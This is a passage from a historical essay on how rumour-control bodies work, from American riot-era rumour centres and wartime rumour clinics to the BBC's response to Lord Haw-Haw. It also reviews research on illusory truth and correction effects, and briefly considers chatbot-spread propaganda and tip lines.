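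The centre could correct that caller, but it learned much less about what Black residents were hearing. The geographer Stephen Young, who studied the records, told KUOW that the city took white people's invented fears more seriously than Black people's credible fears about the police. One log entry from 4 July 1968 supports his view. A caller complained that nine police cars outside a school were encouraging people to riot and made them feel "like monkeys in cage". The caller was objecting to something the police were doing, so the centre could not settle the complaint by refuting rumours.

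Distrust largely explains why some residents did not call the rumour lines. CityLab (2015) reports that Black residents tended to rely on neighbours, relatives and friends. The sociologist Gary Alan Fine told CityLab that people who don't trust the government won't call its rumour line, and that people in the middle of events often have a fair idea of what is happening without calling. Webb recommended a number separate from the police's because callers suspected that officers shaped the news to make the city look good. But he undercut this advice by suggesting that officials spread reassuring rumours themselves, citing Mayor John Lindsay of New York, who had spread the false rumour that the city was quiet.

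Detroit ignored the advice about separation for most of the week. Marks's staff answered the telephones during weekday office hours, and police officers took over at night and at weekends. Callers complained that the officers were abrupt, and an inspector wrote to Marks in August 1968 that rumours were most common when the police were in charge. Pimentel argues that the arrangement probably kept Black callers away. This is plausible, although Seattle's centre was privately run and had a similar problem.

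In 1968, two Black activists in Los Angeles, Celes King III and Luther Fuller, founded a centre that was independent of the city. Its volunteers went to crime scenes and protests to find out what had happened. King, who was not a neutral judge, later called it very effective. The centre did at least reach people whom the official centres missed.

### Why the centres faded

Most of the centres had petered out by the early 1970s. Pimentel considers the end of Detroit's newspaper strike in August 1968 an important factor, since residents could again read the news instead of phoning for it. The timing fits the final drop in calls, from 16.8 a day to 1.3. But the daily average had already fallen by more than half between late March and the summer, while the newspapers were still shut. A local strike also cannot explain why centres dwindled elsewhere.

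A better general explanation for the closures is that the centres were hard to staff and fund between crises. By October 1969, officials at Detroit's Commission on Community Relations were complaining that staffing the centre disrupted their other work. Seattle's centre closed in 1973 as calls fell and city budgets shrank. The University of Washington Libraries, which hold its records, add that the need had changed. King, however, said the Los Angeles centre closed the same year because news organizations had begun to hire more Black people. Baltimore's lasted until at least 2004, but in 1998 it received about a dozen calls a day, and half were from people asking what the service was.

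A bureau that expects surges therefore has to decide what its listeners will do between them. Chicago ran a small service all year and brought in volunteers, many of them students, when it needed them. That seems wiser than borrowing staff from other divisions, as Detroit did, but Chicago's approach works only if the public still remembers the phone number when a crisis comes.

### Forwarding a message to a tip line

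A modern tip line asks people to forward suspicious messages from their phones. A well-known example is Cofacts, run by volunteers from Taiwan's civic technology community. A user of LINE, the country's most popular messaging app, forwards a message to the Cofacts chatbot, which searches a public database of earlier reports. If volunteers have already answered that message, the chatbot sends back their reply. Otherwise, the user can add it to the database for someone to answer. Fact-checking groups in India and elsewhere run similar lines on WhatsApp.

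Forwarded messages avoid one problem the Anti-Lies Bureau had. Sidney House could falsely add Haw-Haw's name to a story because nobody else had a copy of it. A forwarded message keeps its original wording, so volunteers can see exactly what it claims. But they usually can't see who wrote it, and a message that begins "a doctor in Taipei says" may have nothing to do with a doctor.

If somebody has already asked about a claim, software can return the existing reply in seconds, provided it matches the new message to the earlier one. The first person to report a claim has to wait for a volunteer to research it, and the claim can keep spreading in the meantime. Chicago faced the same delay and dealt with it by having people ready to go to the scene, which volunteers working from home cannot easily do.

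The number of reports, like the Bureau's pile of letters, is a poor measure of how far a message has spread. It depends on how many people know about the service, how many doubt the message, and how many of those take the trouble to forward it. Someone who completely believes a false message has no reason to send it to a fact-checker. Chicago's random telephone calls suggest a partial remedy, which is to ask a random sample of people what they have heard lately, including people who would never report anything.

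### From listening to informing

Asking people what they have heard can easily lead to asking who said it. In the summer of 1942 the Office of War Information began recruiting secret civilian "reporters", including bank workers and taxi drivers, to note what people around them were saying. The Library of Congress' *World War II's “Rumor Control” Project* describes how organizers trained them to memorize bits of conversation and enlisted teachers to listen to students. The aim was to record the rumours without naming the people who spread them, which was a safeguard. But one worksheet had the words for a rumour carrier circled, with "Identify the source!" added.

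The organizers knew this could alarm people, and a planning document warned against letting a community feel that "a Gestapo is being organized". An editor underlined "Gestapo", wrote in the margin that one couldn't say that in a government document, and removed the word without addressing the concern.

Britain's Anti-Lies Bureau went further and encouraged people who reported a rumour to question witnesses and trace the culprit. Some of these inquiries led to prosecutions. A Mrs Collins replied that she had no authority to cross-examine her neighbours. She suggested that the Ministry appoint someone in each district to do it, but admitted that the idea was "Hitlerish" and said she would collapse in horror if she had to take the job. An investigation at an electrical works in Manchester traced one story to a young record clerk who had made casual remarks to her colleagues. Her employers refused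 to report her to the police because she was already terrified.

People who write in also bring their own prejudices about who spreads rumours. Correspondents often blamed women, servants or the working classes, and presented themselves as too sensible to be fooled. The manager of a lamp factory in Barnsley worried about the effect of a bombing rumour on the "girls" he employed. A bureau that took such letters at face value would have watched the wrong people, or at least missed some of those spreading rumours.

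The American centres had similar trouble because they were so close to the police. Detroit set up "listening posts" in Black neighbourhoods before the 1967 riot, and Marks had to assure reporters that "we're not spies". Indiana drafted a plan in 1970 that Pimentel describes as, in effect, a spy network in Black communities. Residents who suspected that a rumour line passed information to police intelligence were often right, and each link gave them another reason not to ring.

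Police can also do harm by acting on an unchecked rumour. In April 2015, after the funeral of Freddie Gray, who had died after being injured in police custody, a rumour of a planned "purge" at a Baltimore shopping mall circulated among high school students on Twitter. Police apparently did not send anyone to find out whether it was true. Dozens of officers in riot gear met the 75 to 100 students who arrived at the mall, which is also a transport hub for several schools, and the students threw bottles and rocks. CityLab concludes that the police response seemed to do more than the rumour to escalate the violence.

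### Conversations nobody else can hear

Tip lines can handle AI-made material as long as it arrives as a message. People can forward a synthetic recording or an AI-written article as easily as a human-made one, and volunteers can check it without knowing how it was made. Volume is a greater problem. Genuine callers alone overwhelmed Chicago's ten lines, and an operator with AI agents could flood a tip line with invented reports, or send it hundreds of copies of one story to make a trivial rumour look like a national campaign.

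A long exchange with a persuasive chatbot is much harder to report. People would first have to suspect something was wrong, and in the British debating experiments, how strongly participants felt they had been lied to was almost unrelated to how many false claims they had heard. They would then have to pick out the doubtful statements from among dozens. They might also have to hand over their own half of the conversation, including political opinions or private worries they had told nobody else, which many would understandably be unwilling to do.

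The reports that did arrive would be hard to check. People can add "the chatbot told me" to a story as easily as they could add "Haw-Haw said", and it may lend the story the same authority. A chatbot can answer the same question differently for two people, and a screenshot is easy to forge. The company that runs the chatbot may have a record of the conversation, but if propagandists run the model on their own computers, only they and the user have a log.

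Investigators can do part of what BBC Monitoring did by regularly asking public chatbots the same ordinary questions and keeping the answers. This would show whether the chatbots had begun to repeat a planted story. It would not show what a chatbot tells a user whose history it has stored, and it would miss private bots that contact their targets directly.

To learn what AI systems are telling people, a bureau would need people willing to share their conversations. A panel recruited at random, whose members agree in advance and can remove anything they like, would be more representative than complaints. It would still miss the people who refuse to join, and the rumour centres' experience suggests that many of them would distrust the government. A university or a civic group would probably recruit more of them than a ministry, especially if it promised not to pass names to the police and kept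 that promise.

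## Newspaper rumour clinics and the risk of repeating a rumour

The most direct way to answer a false story is to print it and say what is wrong with it, but some readers will then meet the story for the first time in the reply. During the Second World War, American psychologists and the Office of War Information disagreed about how much this mattered. The psychologists printed rumours in newspapers and refuted them, while the government told editors to print the facts and leave the rumours out. Later experiments suggest that the psychologists were mostly right about stories many people have heard, and that the government had a better case on obscure ones.

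### How the Boston clinic worked

Frances Sweeney, an activist in Boston, worried about the antisemitic, anti-British and defeatist rumours spreading among some of the city's Irish residents. In February 1942 she took the problem to the *Boston Herald*, which called a meeting of local leaders. Gordon Allport, the Harvard psychologist who later helped devise the rumour formula, got them to tell each other what they had heard about the *Queen Mary*, a British liner serving as a troopship that had recently called at Boston. According to *World War II Rumor Clinics Helped America Battle Wild Gossip*, one man had heard a false report that the ship had sunk off the city with great loss of life. Other false stories were that Black soldiers on board had mutinied, and that the ship carried no Jews because the Army had exempted them from serving overseas.

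The *Herald* printed its first Rumor Clinic column on 1 March. Robert Knapp, a student of Allport's, ran the research from an office in the state's Committee on Public Safety. Official agencies supplied the rumours for the first column, but by the second, readers were sending in their own, in letters they had to sign. By the third week the clinic had more rumours than it could analyse or print, according to a history article quoted in Mind Hacks' *The World War Two rumour labs*.

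The clinic also had about 300 "morale wardens", among them bartenders, waitresses, union representatives and insurance salesmen, who reported rumours and sometimes traced them. New England Historical Society's *The Boston Herald Rumor Clinic of World War II* describes how Sweeney, herself a warden, traced a rumour that Indian soldiers at Fort Devens, an army base, were raping and killing white people. A *Herald* editor had heard it from a friend, who had heard it from an artist. The artist named a second artist, who had heard it in a bar from a union official. The official told Sweeney that it began when a soldier at the base complained that Indians had no sense of humour. Only the official's word supports this origin, but by then Sweeney knew where the rumour had been circulating, and an Italian-language newspaper printed a refutation.

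For each rumour it chose, the clinic obtained an answer from someone expected to know the facts. One reader had heard that army canteens were charging soldiers exorbitant prices for cigarettes and beer. As Atlas Obscura's *During WWII, ‘Rumor Clinics’ Were Set Up to Dispel Morale-Damaging Gossip* shows, the column printed the rumour in italics, then the word FACT, then a statement from the Army's public relations staff that soldiers could buy goods at the canteens at greatly reduced rates. The Army was not a neutral source on its own prices, and a price list would have been better evidence.

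The psychologists often added a few lines on why that kind of rumour appealed to people. A council then vetted the column. Its members included the Boston police commissioner, the state's attorney general, and representatives of the unions and the chamber of commerce, according to Mental Floss' *How 'Rumor Clinics' Fought Fake News 80 Years Ago*. After publication, factories pinned the column to notice boards, department stores put it in pay envelopes, and laundries sent it out with clean washing. Many people who had not sought out rumours must have received them this way.

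Knapp said in The Harvard Crimson's *Faculty Members Edit Rumor Clinic* that the clinic could not disprove every rumour and mainly wanted to make the public "rumor conscious". He also admitted that it could not handle stories about military secrets and had not followed up any of the scores of tales it had received about the *Queen Mary*. Allport had used the same ship to show why a rumour clinic was needed, but secrecy prevented the clinic from clarifying the truth about it.

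Sources disagree about how many clinics followed Boston's. Atlas Obscura says at least a dozen were running at one time. Mental Floss cites a January 1943 *New York Times* report that as many as 40 newspapers had their own versions, and Behavioral Scientist counts more than 50 additional clinics in less than a year. The sources may be counting different things, since students, women's groups and university clubs ran some of the clinics. Oregon's state defence council had an official version, a Rumor and Propaganda Division, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *We Are Being Invaded With Lies and Propaganda*.

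### What people sent in

Allport and Postman later reported on 1,000 rumours from the summer of 1942. They classed 65.9 per cent as divisive, meaning they set people against a group on their own side. Another 25.4 per cent expressed fear, 2 per cent were wishful, and the rest fitted none of these classes.

"Divisive" is a broad label. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Anti-Jewish Rumors Occupy Third Place in the United States, Survey Establishes* gives a finer breakdown from Knapp's office, with totals close enough to suggest that it describes the same collection. Rumours against the Roosevelt administration made up 21.3 per cent, those against the Army and Navy 19.4 per cent, antisemitic rumours 9.3 per cent, anti-British rumours 7.3 per cent and anti-Black rumours 3.1 per cent.

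About 41 per cent of all the rumours, and most of the divisive ones, attacked the government or its armed forces. Such complaints are often partly true, and a council that included the police commissioner and the attorney general was badly placed to decide which were mere rumour.

### The government's case against the clinics

The Office of War Information planned its own clinics at universities, but officials were uneasy about letting social scientists control information, and the plan stalled. In October 1942 the office issued guidelines for local groups. Groups that wanted to start a clinic received a long questionnaire and then a manual, known as the "rumor bible", which used *Herald* columns as examples of mistakes.

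Its paper of February 1943 set out the objections more calmly. The Office of War Information warned that careless rumour-fighting could do harm in seven ways:

1. It circulates the rumours it denies.
2. It circulates more rumours than it effectively denies.
3. It makes a community too conscious of rumours.
4. It creates widespread unease, in which new rumours grow.
5. It exaggerates the enemy's cleverness and success.
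6. It denies some kinds of rumour and so leaves other kinds freer to circulate.
7. It lets one group take over the work, which then denies whatever offends that group and overlooks the rest.

The third danger was what Knapp was aiming for. The first two concern repetition, and experiments can test them. The sixth and seventh concern who chooses, and apply to a government office at least as much as to a newspaper. The paper gave no figures for any of the seven.

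The office wanted newspapers and civic groups to "blanket" a rumour with information that never mentioned it, rather than deny it. An earlier release, quoted by Karey in *The Rumor Project*, described rumour control as finding and filling gaps in what the community had been told. An editor who followed this advice about the canteens would have printed their prices beside those of the shops in town and said nothing about overcharging. Readers who had never heard the rumour would have learned only the prices. But readers who had heard it might not have noticed that the price list answered it. The method also doesn't help when the missing facts are secret.

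The office thought that hate rumours needed different treatment because factual denials had little effect on them. When somebody exposed one, another expressing the same hatred replaced it. Editors who printed a hate rumour were to place it in a long list of similar ones about other groups. The office's example began with "The British are getting rich on the war" and then made the same charge against big business, labour, farmers, Catholics, Jews, Baptists and Stalin. A reader who agreed with the line about Jews would see that other people were telling the same story about Baptists, and might begin to doubt the story.

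Printing the versions side by side is clever, but it raises the office's own second danger, since a newspaper that wanted to answer one slander would have to print eight. A reader might also conclude that somebody must be getting rich and pick a favourite culprit. Nobody seems to have tested the method at the time. It deserves a test now, because a language model can produce the same accusation against any number of groups in seconds. Seeing the versions together would show readers the template they share, which a rebuttal of a single version cannot do.

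### What the wartime evidence shows

The clinics' founders made only modest claims for them. Allport and Postman wrote that it was hard to measure whether the clinics had reduced the spread of rumours, though they thought the public had acquired a degree of "rumor immunity". In 1954 Allport doubted that exposing a rumour changed any deep prejudice, and thought that at most it warned people whose prejudice was mild. His view on hate rumours was by then close to that of his old opponents in the government.

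Allport and Postman did have one useful piece of data, from a 1945 paper reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). On 20 February 1942 they asked about 200 college students whether American losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the official report had stated, and 68 per cent said they were. Three days later President Roosevelt gave a broadcast denying the rumours and repeating the official account. On 25 February the researchers asked a similar group of students the same question. About two-thirds of those who had missed the speech thought the losses were greater than reported, compared with about 44 per cent of those who had heard or read it.

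The denial probably changed minds, at least for two days. Students who trusted Roosevelt were probably more likely to listen to him, but if that were the whole explanation, the share of doubters among students who missed the speech would have been noticeably higher than the original 68 per cent, and it was not.

The study doesn't show whether it made them more accurate, because the researchers counted anyone who doubted the official report as a believer in rumours. The New England Historical Society points out that the administration had kept the extent of the losses from the public, so people had good reason to doubt the report. The study may therefore have measured willingness to accept the official version rather than accuracy.

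Gordon Allport's brother Floyd and Milton Lepkin studied why some people believed wartime rumours of waste and special privilege. Psychologists still cite their 1945 paper for its finding that people were more likely to believe a rumour they had heard before. The finding fits the government's fear of repeating rumours, but it does not prove that repetition caused belief, because someone who has heard a rumour several times probably lives among people who believe it.

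Comparing a rumour column's readers with non-readers raises a similar problem, because people who choose to read refutations may already have been sceptical. Researchers have to choose at random who sees a column to measure its effect, and nobody did this for the clinics.

### Repetition and belief

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. In the usual experiment, people read a set of statements and later judge the truth of a longer set, about half of which is new to them. The common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth.

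Studies often find the effect, but its size is uncertain. In *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) set out to update a 2010 meta-analysis, which had pooled the results of 51 studies and put the effect at between 0.39 and 0.50 standard deviations. Psychologists consider that medium-sized. They gave up on a new estimate because too many papers left out the necessary numbers. The 2010 team had already had to fill in the standard deviations for 23 of the 51 studies from other researchers' data. Journals are also more likely to publish positive results, so the true effect may well be smaller.

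A careful recent test did find a smaller effect. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, showed 296 American adults 36 false statements and asked how interesting each one was. Half concerned conspiracies, such as mind-control devices in vaccines, and half were trivia. The participants then rated 72 statements, including the first 36, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The average rating was 2.83 for new conspiracy statements and 2.91 for repeated ones, compared with 2.80 and 2.95 for trivia.

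One earlier exposure therefore added about a tenth of a point, and the average stayed on the "false" side of the scale. That is too little to turn a sceptic into a believer, though a campaign that repeats a claim to millions could still benefit. Time's *How to Combat Gossip* explains that each repetition of a rumour adds less to belief than the one before. A bureau therefore does little further damage by quoting a story everybody knows, but it runs a greater risk with one that is new to its readers.

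Participants in these experiments usually get no hint that a statement is false. A rebuttal gives readers one, so the illusory truth effect alone cannot show that rebuttals do harm.

### The backfire effect

Two results from the 2000s suggested that repeating a false claim in order to correct it could lead people to believe it. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave people a correction stating that Iraq had not possessed weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who read it were more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who did not. In the other study, people read a leaflet from the US Centers for Disease Control that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Those tested immediately sorted myths from facts almost perfectly. Those tested 30 minutes later made more mistakes, more often mistaking a myth for a fact than the reverse, and were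 less willing to get the vaccine.

The first result suggests that people hold their beliefs more firmly to defend their politics. The second suggests that familiarity is the cause, because readers remember the myth but forget that it was labelled false. But comparing an immediate test with a later one mainly shows forgetting. To show that the leaflet backfired, researchers would need to find that its readers ended up worse informed than people who had never seen it.

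The Iraq result did not generalize. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarized issues on which they expected backfire, but no correction produced it. Nyhan (2021) himself argued in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* that other researchers and the press had made too much of the original finding. He concluded that corrections usually leave people somewhat better informed, but that the improvement often fades.

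In *Fact-Checking*, Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020) pooled 30 studies of political fact-checks, with 20,963 participants in total. On average, fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by a modest 0.29 standard deviations. About 61 per cent of people who saw a fact-check held more accurate beliefs than the average person who did not.

### An experiment on "death panels"

Two experiments from 2010 resemble the wartime dispute more closely. During the debate over President Obama's health reform, opponents spread a rumour that "death panels" of officials would decide whether elderly or disabled people deserved care. Adam Berinsky tested several replies and describes them in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015). The figures below, for 876 people who paid attention to the survey, come from Cooperman's summary, *How to Handle Rumors*.

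| What people read | Share who rejected the rumour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% |
| The rumour alone | 46% |
| The rumour, with facts from medical and retirement associations | 60% |
| The same, plus a Democrat's denial | 60% |
| The same, plus a Republican's denial | 69% |

The Republican did best because he had no political reason to defend the reform. A bureau can apply this by finding someone who would lose something by telling the truth and getting that person to speak. The Army's public relations staff, by contrast, had an interest in vouching for the Army's prices.

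The table does not support Cooperman's conclusion that answering a rumour can backfire and reinforce it. People who read the rumour with any of the corrections rejected it at least as often as people who read nothing. The closest result to a backfire was a drop in support for the reform itself. After reading the Democrat's denial, 37 per cent supported it, compared with 51 per cent of those who read nothing, but that gap is not among the differences reported as statistically reliable.

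In the second experiment, some people read accurate information about the law with no mention of the rumour, which was essentially the government's blanketing method. Of these, 54 per cent rejected the rumour, compared with 60 per cent of people who read the rumour with the Republican's correction and 48 per cent of those who read only the rumour. Naming the rumour and refuting it did slightly better than blanketing it, but the replies also came from different speakers, which may explain some of the difference. The advantage had disappeared a month later.

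The government was right that repeating a rumour can make people less likely to reject it. Berinsky showed some participants the text of the rumour again and asked them who had made each statement. This repetition cut rejection of the rumour from 54 to 42 per cent among people who had seen no correction, and from 62 to 58 per cent among people who had. The correction still helped, but the repetition offset part of its effect. A rebuttal should therefore state the claim once, briefly, and devote the rest to the facts.

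### How long corrections last and who learns of the claim

In Berinsky's first experiment, the share rejecting the rumour after the Republican's denial fell by 10 percentage points within a week, and that group was no longer reliably distinguishable from the others. Porter and Wood (2021) found longer-lasting effects in *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, which tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Most of the effects lasted more than two weeks.

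One likely reason for the difference is that politicians kept talking about death panels. In July 2010, after the reform had become law, 33 per cent of Americans in one poll still believed the rumour. A single rebuttal cannot counter a claim that a party repeats every week, so a bureau should expect to republish its answer for as long as the claim keeps coming back. The *Herald*'s weekly column was poorly suited to this because it usually moved on to a new rumour.

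The other worry is that a refutation could introduce the claim to people who had never heard it. For a wartime survey, *Penetration of Axis propaganda*, interviewers showed 800 people in New York and Boston five statements, four of them from enemy shortwave broadcasts. On average, 6.8 per cent of them had heard a given statement. If a newspaper with typical readers had refuted it, about 93 in every 100 readers would have heard it there first.

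*Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes three experiments, with 1,718 people, on correcting claims that were new to the participants. Overall, when questioned a week later, those who had read a claim together with its correction believed it no more than people who had seen neither. This is the best evidence against the first of the seven dangers.

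It does not remove the danger, because participants in an experiment read the whole correction. Newspaper readers may read only the italics, and the people they tell will hear even less. In Allport and Postman's picture-description experiments, about 70 per cent of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, while short, slogan-like statements survived. The experiments did not test rebuttals, but a six-word rumour would probably survive retelling better than a sixty-word refutation.

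A public reply also draws attention from people who don't care whether a story is true, and it can help the story spread, as the *Daily Mirror*'s column did with the story of the slow town clock.

### When to answer

A bureau should answer a claim publicly when a substantial share of the answer's audience will have heard the claim by the time the answer appears. Otherwise it should log the claim, reply privately to anyone who asks, and publish any missing facts without mentioning the claim. The exception is a claim that could get somebody hurt before the bureau can measure its spread.

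A rough calculation shows what "substantial" might mean. Porter and Wood found that a fact-check lowered belief in a false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing the claim without a correction raised belief by less than 0.07. Suppose, pessimistically, that half of all readers forget the correction and remember only the claim. Suppose also that those who forget but already knew the claim are no worse off than before.

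Take 100 readers, 7 of whom had already heard the claim, as with the average statement in the Axis survey. Half of those 7 benefit, for a total gain of about 2.1 points (3.5 × 0.59). Of the other 93, half are left with a claim they had never met, for a total loss of about 3.3 points (46.5 × 0.07). The bureau would have done better to keep quiet. If 30 of the 100 had heard it, the gain would be 8.9 points and the loss 2.5. With b for the benefit and c for the harm, the share at which the two balance is

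c ÷ (b + c) = 0.07 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 11 per cent

The 11 per cent balance depends on which evidence is used. In Berinsky's table, adding the associations' facts raised rejection by 14 percentage points and seeing the rumour alone lowered it by 11, which would put the balance at 44 per cent. If nearly everyone remembers the correction, as the experiments by Ecker and his colleagues imply, the balance falls towards zero. The calculation also leaves out how much harm the claim would do and what else the staff could be doing. Still, it shows why a reply that is sensible for one audience can be foolish for another.

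This also means that a bureau can reduce the risk of repeating a rumour by choosing an audience that is likely to have heard it. After Sweeney traced the rumour to a bar in Boston's North End, her refutation appeared in an Italian-language newspaper. A notice in one neighbourhood, or a reply underneath the original post, reaches a group in which many people already know the story, while a national press conference mostly reaches people who do not.

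One TikTok video from Newstop Africa, the outlet with an AI newsreader that OpenAI investigated, had 87 views. Suppose it contained a false story about an election, and a national bureau rebutted it in a statement that reached a million people. At most 87 of them, or fewer than one in 10,000, would already have seen the video. Instead of rebutting it, the bureau should save a copy, report the account if it breaks the platform's rules, and make sure accurate information about the election is easy to find.

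The bureau should also watch for the same story in other words. Three hundred versions with 87 views each would add up to 26,100 views. Even if every view came from a different person, that is under 3 per cent of the million. But if most of the viewers lived in one town of 50,000, a reply in that town would be worth making. The bureau has to count the audience for all versions of the claim together, because no single post would reach the threshold.

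The picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that spread on 22 May 2023 called for the opposite response, because many people had seen it within minutes and some were already acting on it. The image, apparently AI-made, spread on Twitter through accounts including one posing as a Bloomberg news feed, and American share prices dipped briefly. The fire department in Arlington, Virginia, which covers the area, quickly announced that there had been no explosion.

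By the rule above, this was the right decision. The fire department was a good choice of speaker because it would have been called to any fire. Its announcement did not have to include the picture or explain how it was made. Investigating whether software had generated the image would have taken longer, and people near the Pentagon needed to know only that the building was not on fire.

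## Answering enemy broadcasts, from wartime radio to government social media accounts

A newspaper that refuted an obscure rumour risked introducing it to its own readers. The BBC had less reason to fear this in the winter of 1939–40, because so many people in Britain had already heard German radio. It still preferred not to answer Lord Haw-Haw by name, and tried to draw his listeners away with popular speakers and better news. The French foreign ministry, by contrast, now replies to hostile posts directly, often with a joke. Reasonable figures exist for how many people these replies reached, but hardly any for how many they persuaded.

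### Who listened to Hamburg

The BBC's research department circulated its main survey in March 1940, drawing on 34,000 interviews, 750 written questionnaires and a separate poll of 5,000 people. It found that at the end of January, one in six British adults listened to Hamburg regularly, three in six listened occasionally and two in six never did. That came to about 6 million regular and 18 million occasional listeners. Doherty, in *German Wireless Propaganda in English*, suspects these figures are too high. Newspapers had made Haw-Haw fashionable, so people may have exaggerated how often they listened. A wartime BBC monitor also told Doherty that the corporation wanted big numbers to help it win funds, though the monitor admitted this was only his opinion.

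The survey is a weaker guide to the broadcasts' effects. Hamburg constantly told its audience that the ordinary British worker would gain nothing from the war. Among regular listeners, 39 per cent expected big business to gain, against 30 per cent of those who never listened. But regular listeners also followed public affairs more closely and were more likely to have an opinion. The research department saw little sign that Hamburg had given them their views.

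The points that listeners admired were awkward to refute. When the BBC asked which "really good points" Hamburg had made, the most common answer, given by 14.5 per cent, was its description of slums, unemployment and other hardship in Britain. Only 0.8 per cent mentioned its allegations about Jewish influence. The slums were real, and Frederick Ogilvie, the BBC's director general, thought some of the housing talks were almost indistinguishable from articles in the left-wing British press.

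### Reply, jam or ignore

Several newspapers wanted the BBC to respond to Lord Haw-Haw's broadcasts. The Conversation's *Lord Haw-Haw* recounts that the *Daily Mirror* called for "some equally bland announcer" to answer him every evening. The Foreign Office sent the Ministry of Information lists of German statements to rebut, including the slogan "Germany is a peace-loving nation".

J.S. Macgregor, a BBC official on loan to the Ministry, replied that asserting the truth was "often more effective than the denial of a lie". He argued that the BBC had earned its reputation abroad by avoiding bias and could lose it by quarrelling with every German bulletin. Quarrelling would also let the Germans choose the subject. Ogilvie wanted to attack "on British terms not those of Haw-Haw", and some BBC programmes did. A Ministry of Information list of talks for March 1940 includes a series called *Under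 Nazi Rule*, which covered sport, the courts, the churches and the press in Germany.

Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, also thought a direct reply would help Haw-Haw. When he heard in January 1940 that London might put up a speaker against Haw-Haw, he wrote in his diary that this would be "the best thing that could happen". But Goebbels had a high opinion of his own broadcasters, so his confidence doesn't prove that a reply would have failed.

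Jamming had supporters too, including the War Office. The BBC objected in July 1940 that the Germans controlled about 50 stations while it had 12, and that jamming would show listeners that the government feared what they might hear. Officials also expected Germany to retaliate, and thought Britain would be worse off as a result because Germany's rulers had more to fear from foreign broadcasts than Britain's did.

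The BBC German Service began in 1938. According to the University of Exeter, it told Germans on 6 April 1940 that their navy had sunk 52 Norwegian ships and killed 392 people. Germans faced prison or even execution for listening to foreign stations. Those who took the risk clearly wanted the news, but nobody could count them reliably while listening was a crime.

Britain never banned listening to German broadcasts. The Ministry of Information tried persuasion instead. Its advertisement *What do I do* (1940) told people who came across a German station to "switch 'em off or tune 'em out".

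### Answers that did not mention Haw-Haw

As a compromise, the BBC had the barrister Norman Birkett give a weekly talk after the nine o'clock news, starting in February 1940. Its real purpose, he wrote, was to answer German propaganda "without saying so, and without naming any particular broadcaster".

The talk's timing mattered as much as its content. About 16 million people typically heard the nine o'clock news. If a talk followed, 9 million stayed for it, 6 million switched to Hamburg's 9.15 broadcast, and the rest tried another station or switched off. A speaker interesting enough to keep people from changing stations would have achieved much of the talk's purpose, whatever he said. BBC planners also considered putting the comedian George Formby or the singer Gracie Fields in that slot.

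By the end of February, regular listening to Hamburg had fallen by a third in about a month. The decline began in January, before Birkett's first talk, so his talks cannot have caused all of it. In July, an MP asked whether anyone tested the effect of such talks on the public mind. The Minister of Information described the BBC's daily audience survey and its reports from listeners (Hansard, 1940), neither of which would have shown whether a talk had changed what anyone believed.

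Some later talks in Birkett's slot did discuss Haw-Haw openly. When the BBC asked 280 local correspondents about the series in June 1940, very few reported that people liked those talks. The manager of a Yorkshire company that relayed radio programmes to subscribers complained that after each one he was "inundated with requests for Haw-Haw broadcasts". This evidence is impressionistic, but it comes from people who had no stake in the argument at the BBC.

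*The Ear of Britain*, the February 1940 documentary that told the public about the BBC's transcripts, also had a mixed reception. *Confronting Lord Haw–Haw* describes a scene in which a family's men wait until the women have gone to the kitchen before tuning in to Hamburg, to avoid upsetting them. The women come back furious, and a man calmly explains that men take a different view. The scene probably did little to persuade women who listened to Hamburg themselves to stop.

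*Use of Records of Haw-Haw*, a pair of memos from March 1940, contains an argument over whether to rebut Haw-Haw in village halls. John Hilton, a professor at the Ministry, wanted to send local speakers a gramophone record of Haw-Haw on British poverty, with a script refuting him. A BBC series had already used recordings of Hitler's speeches in this way. Hilton's colleague Wellington replied that audiences would ask about Haw-Haw's other allegations, which a mediocre speaker could not answer. The record might also remind them that they thought there was "something to be said for" his views.

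Wellington had the better case, and Hilton's postscript strengthens it. Hilton counted it an advantage that anyone in the hall who criticized British society would be "automatically ranged with Haw-Haw". A rebuttal that works this way discredits people with genuine complaints, who are the people a government most needs to persuade.

American radio was more willing to argue point by point. In *Our Secret Weapon*, which CBS broadcast in 1942 and 1943, actors read out claims from Axis short-wave stations, and Rex Stout, who wrote the Nero Wolfe detective stories, rebutted them. Few Americans listened to those stations, so Stout was mostly refuting claims his audience had never heard. The programme may have taught listeners to distrust Axis radio, but not many of them can have believed its claims beforehand.

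### When Hamburg had the news first

Officials who disagreed about rebuttals still agreed that the BBC needed fuller and faster news. In the first fortnight of the war, its single home station had broadcast about ten hours of recorded music a day and 45 programmes of theatre organ. The Spectator (1940) printed a satire in which a retired major welcomes a reply to Haw-Haw as a change from "the everlasting drone of cinema organs".

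But the BBC could not report news that the government withheld. On the evening of 16 March 1940, German aircraft raided the naval base at Scapa Flow, in Orkney, and killed the first British civilian to die in an air raid. The BBC was ordered to hold the story until the Admiralty issued a bulletin. German stations broadcast their version at 3.40 the next morning and repeated it at least seven times in four languages. The BBC first mentioned the raid at one in the afternoon, 17 hours after it happened. By then, people who had heard a German station already knew that there had been a raid.

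Joyce had another scoop on 3 April. Officials had forbidden the BBC to announce British Cabinet changes at nine o'clock, so Joyce broke the news to British listeners at 11.15. A BBC news editor asked whether an anti-Haw-Haw campaign was worth the trouble "if he finds such efficient allies".

The confusion began in the first days of the war. *Chaos and Censorship in the Second World War* (Irving, 2014) describes how the War Office released the news that British troops were in France, banned it within hours, and then lifted the ban at 2.55 in the morning. While the ban was in force, police occupied newspaper offices and stopped newspaper trains. Paris radio had broadcast the story the previous day.

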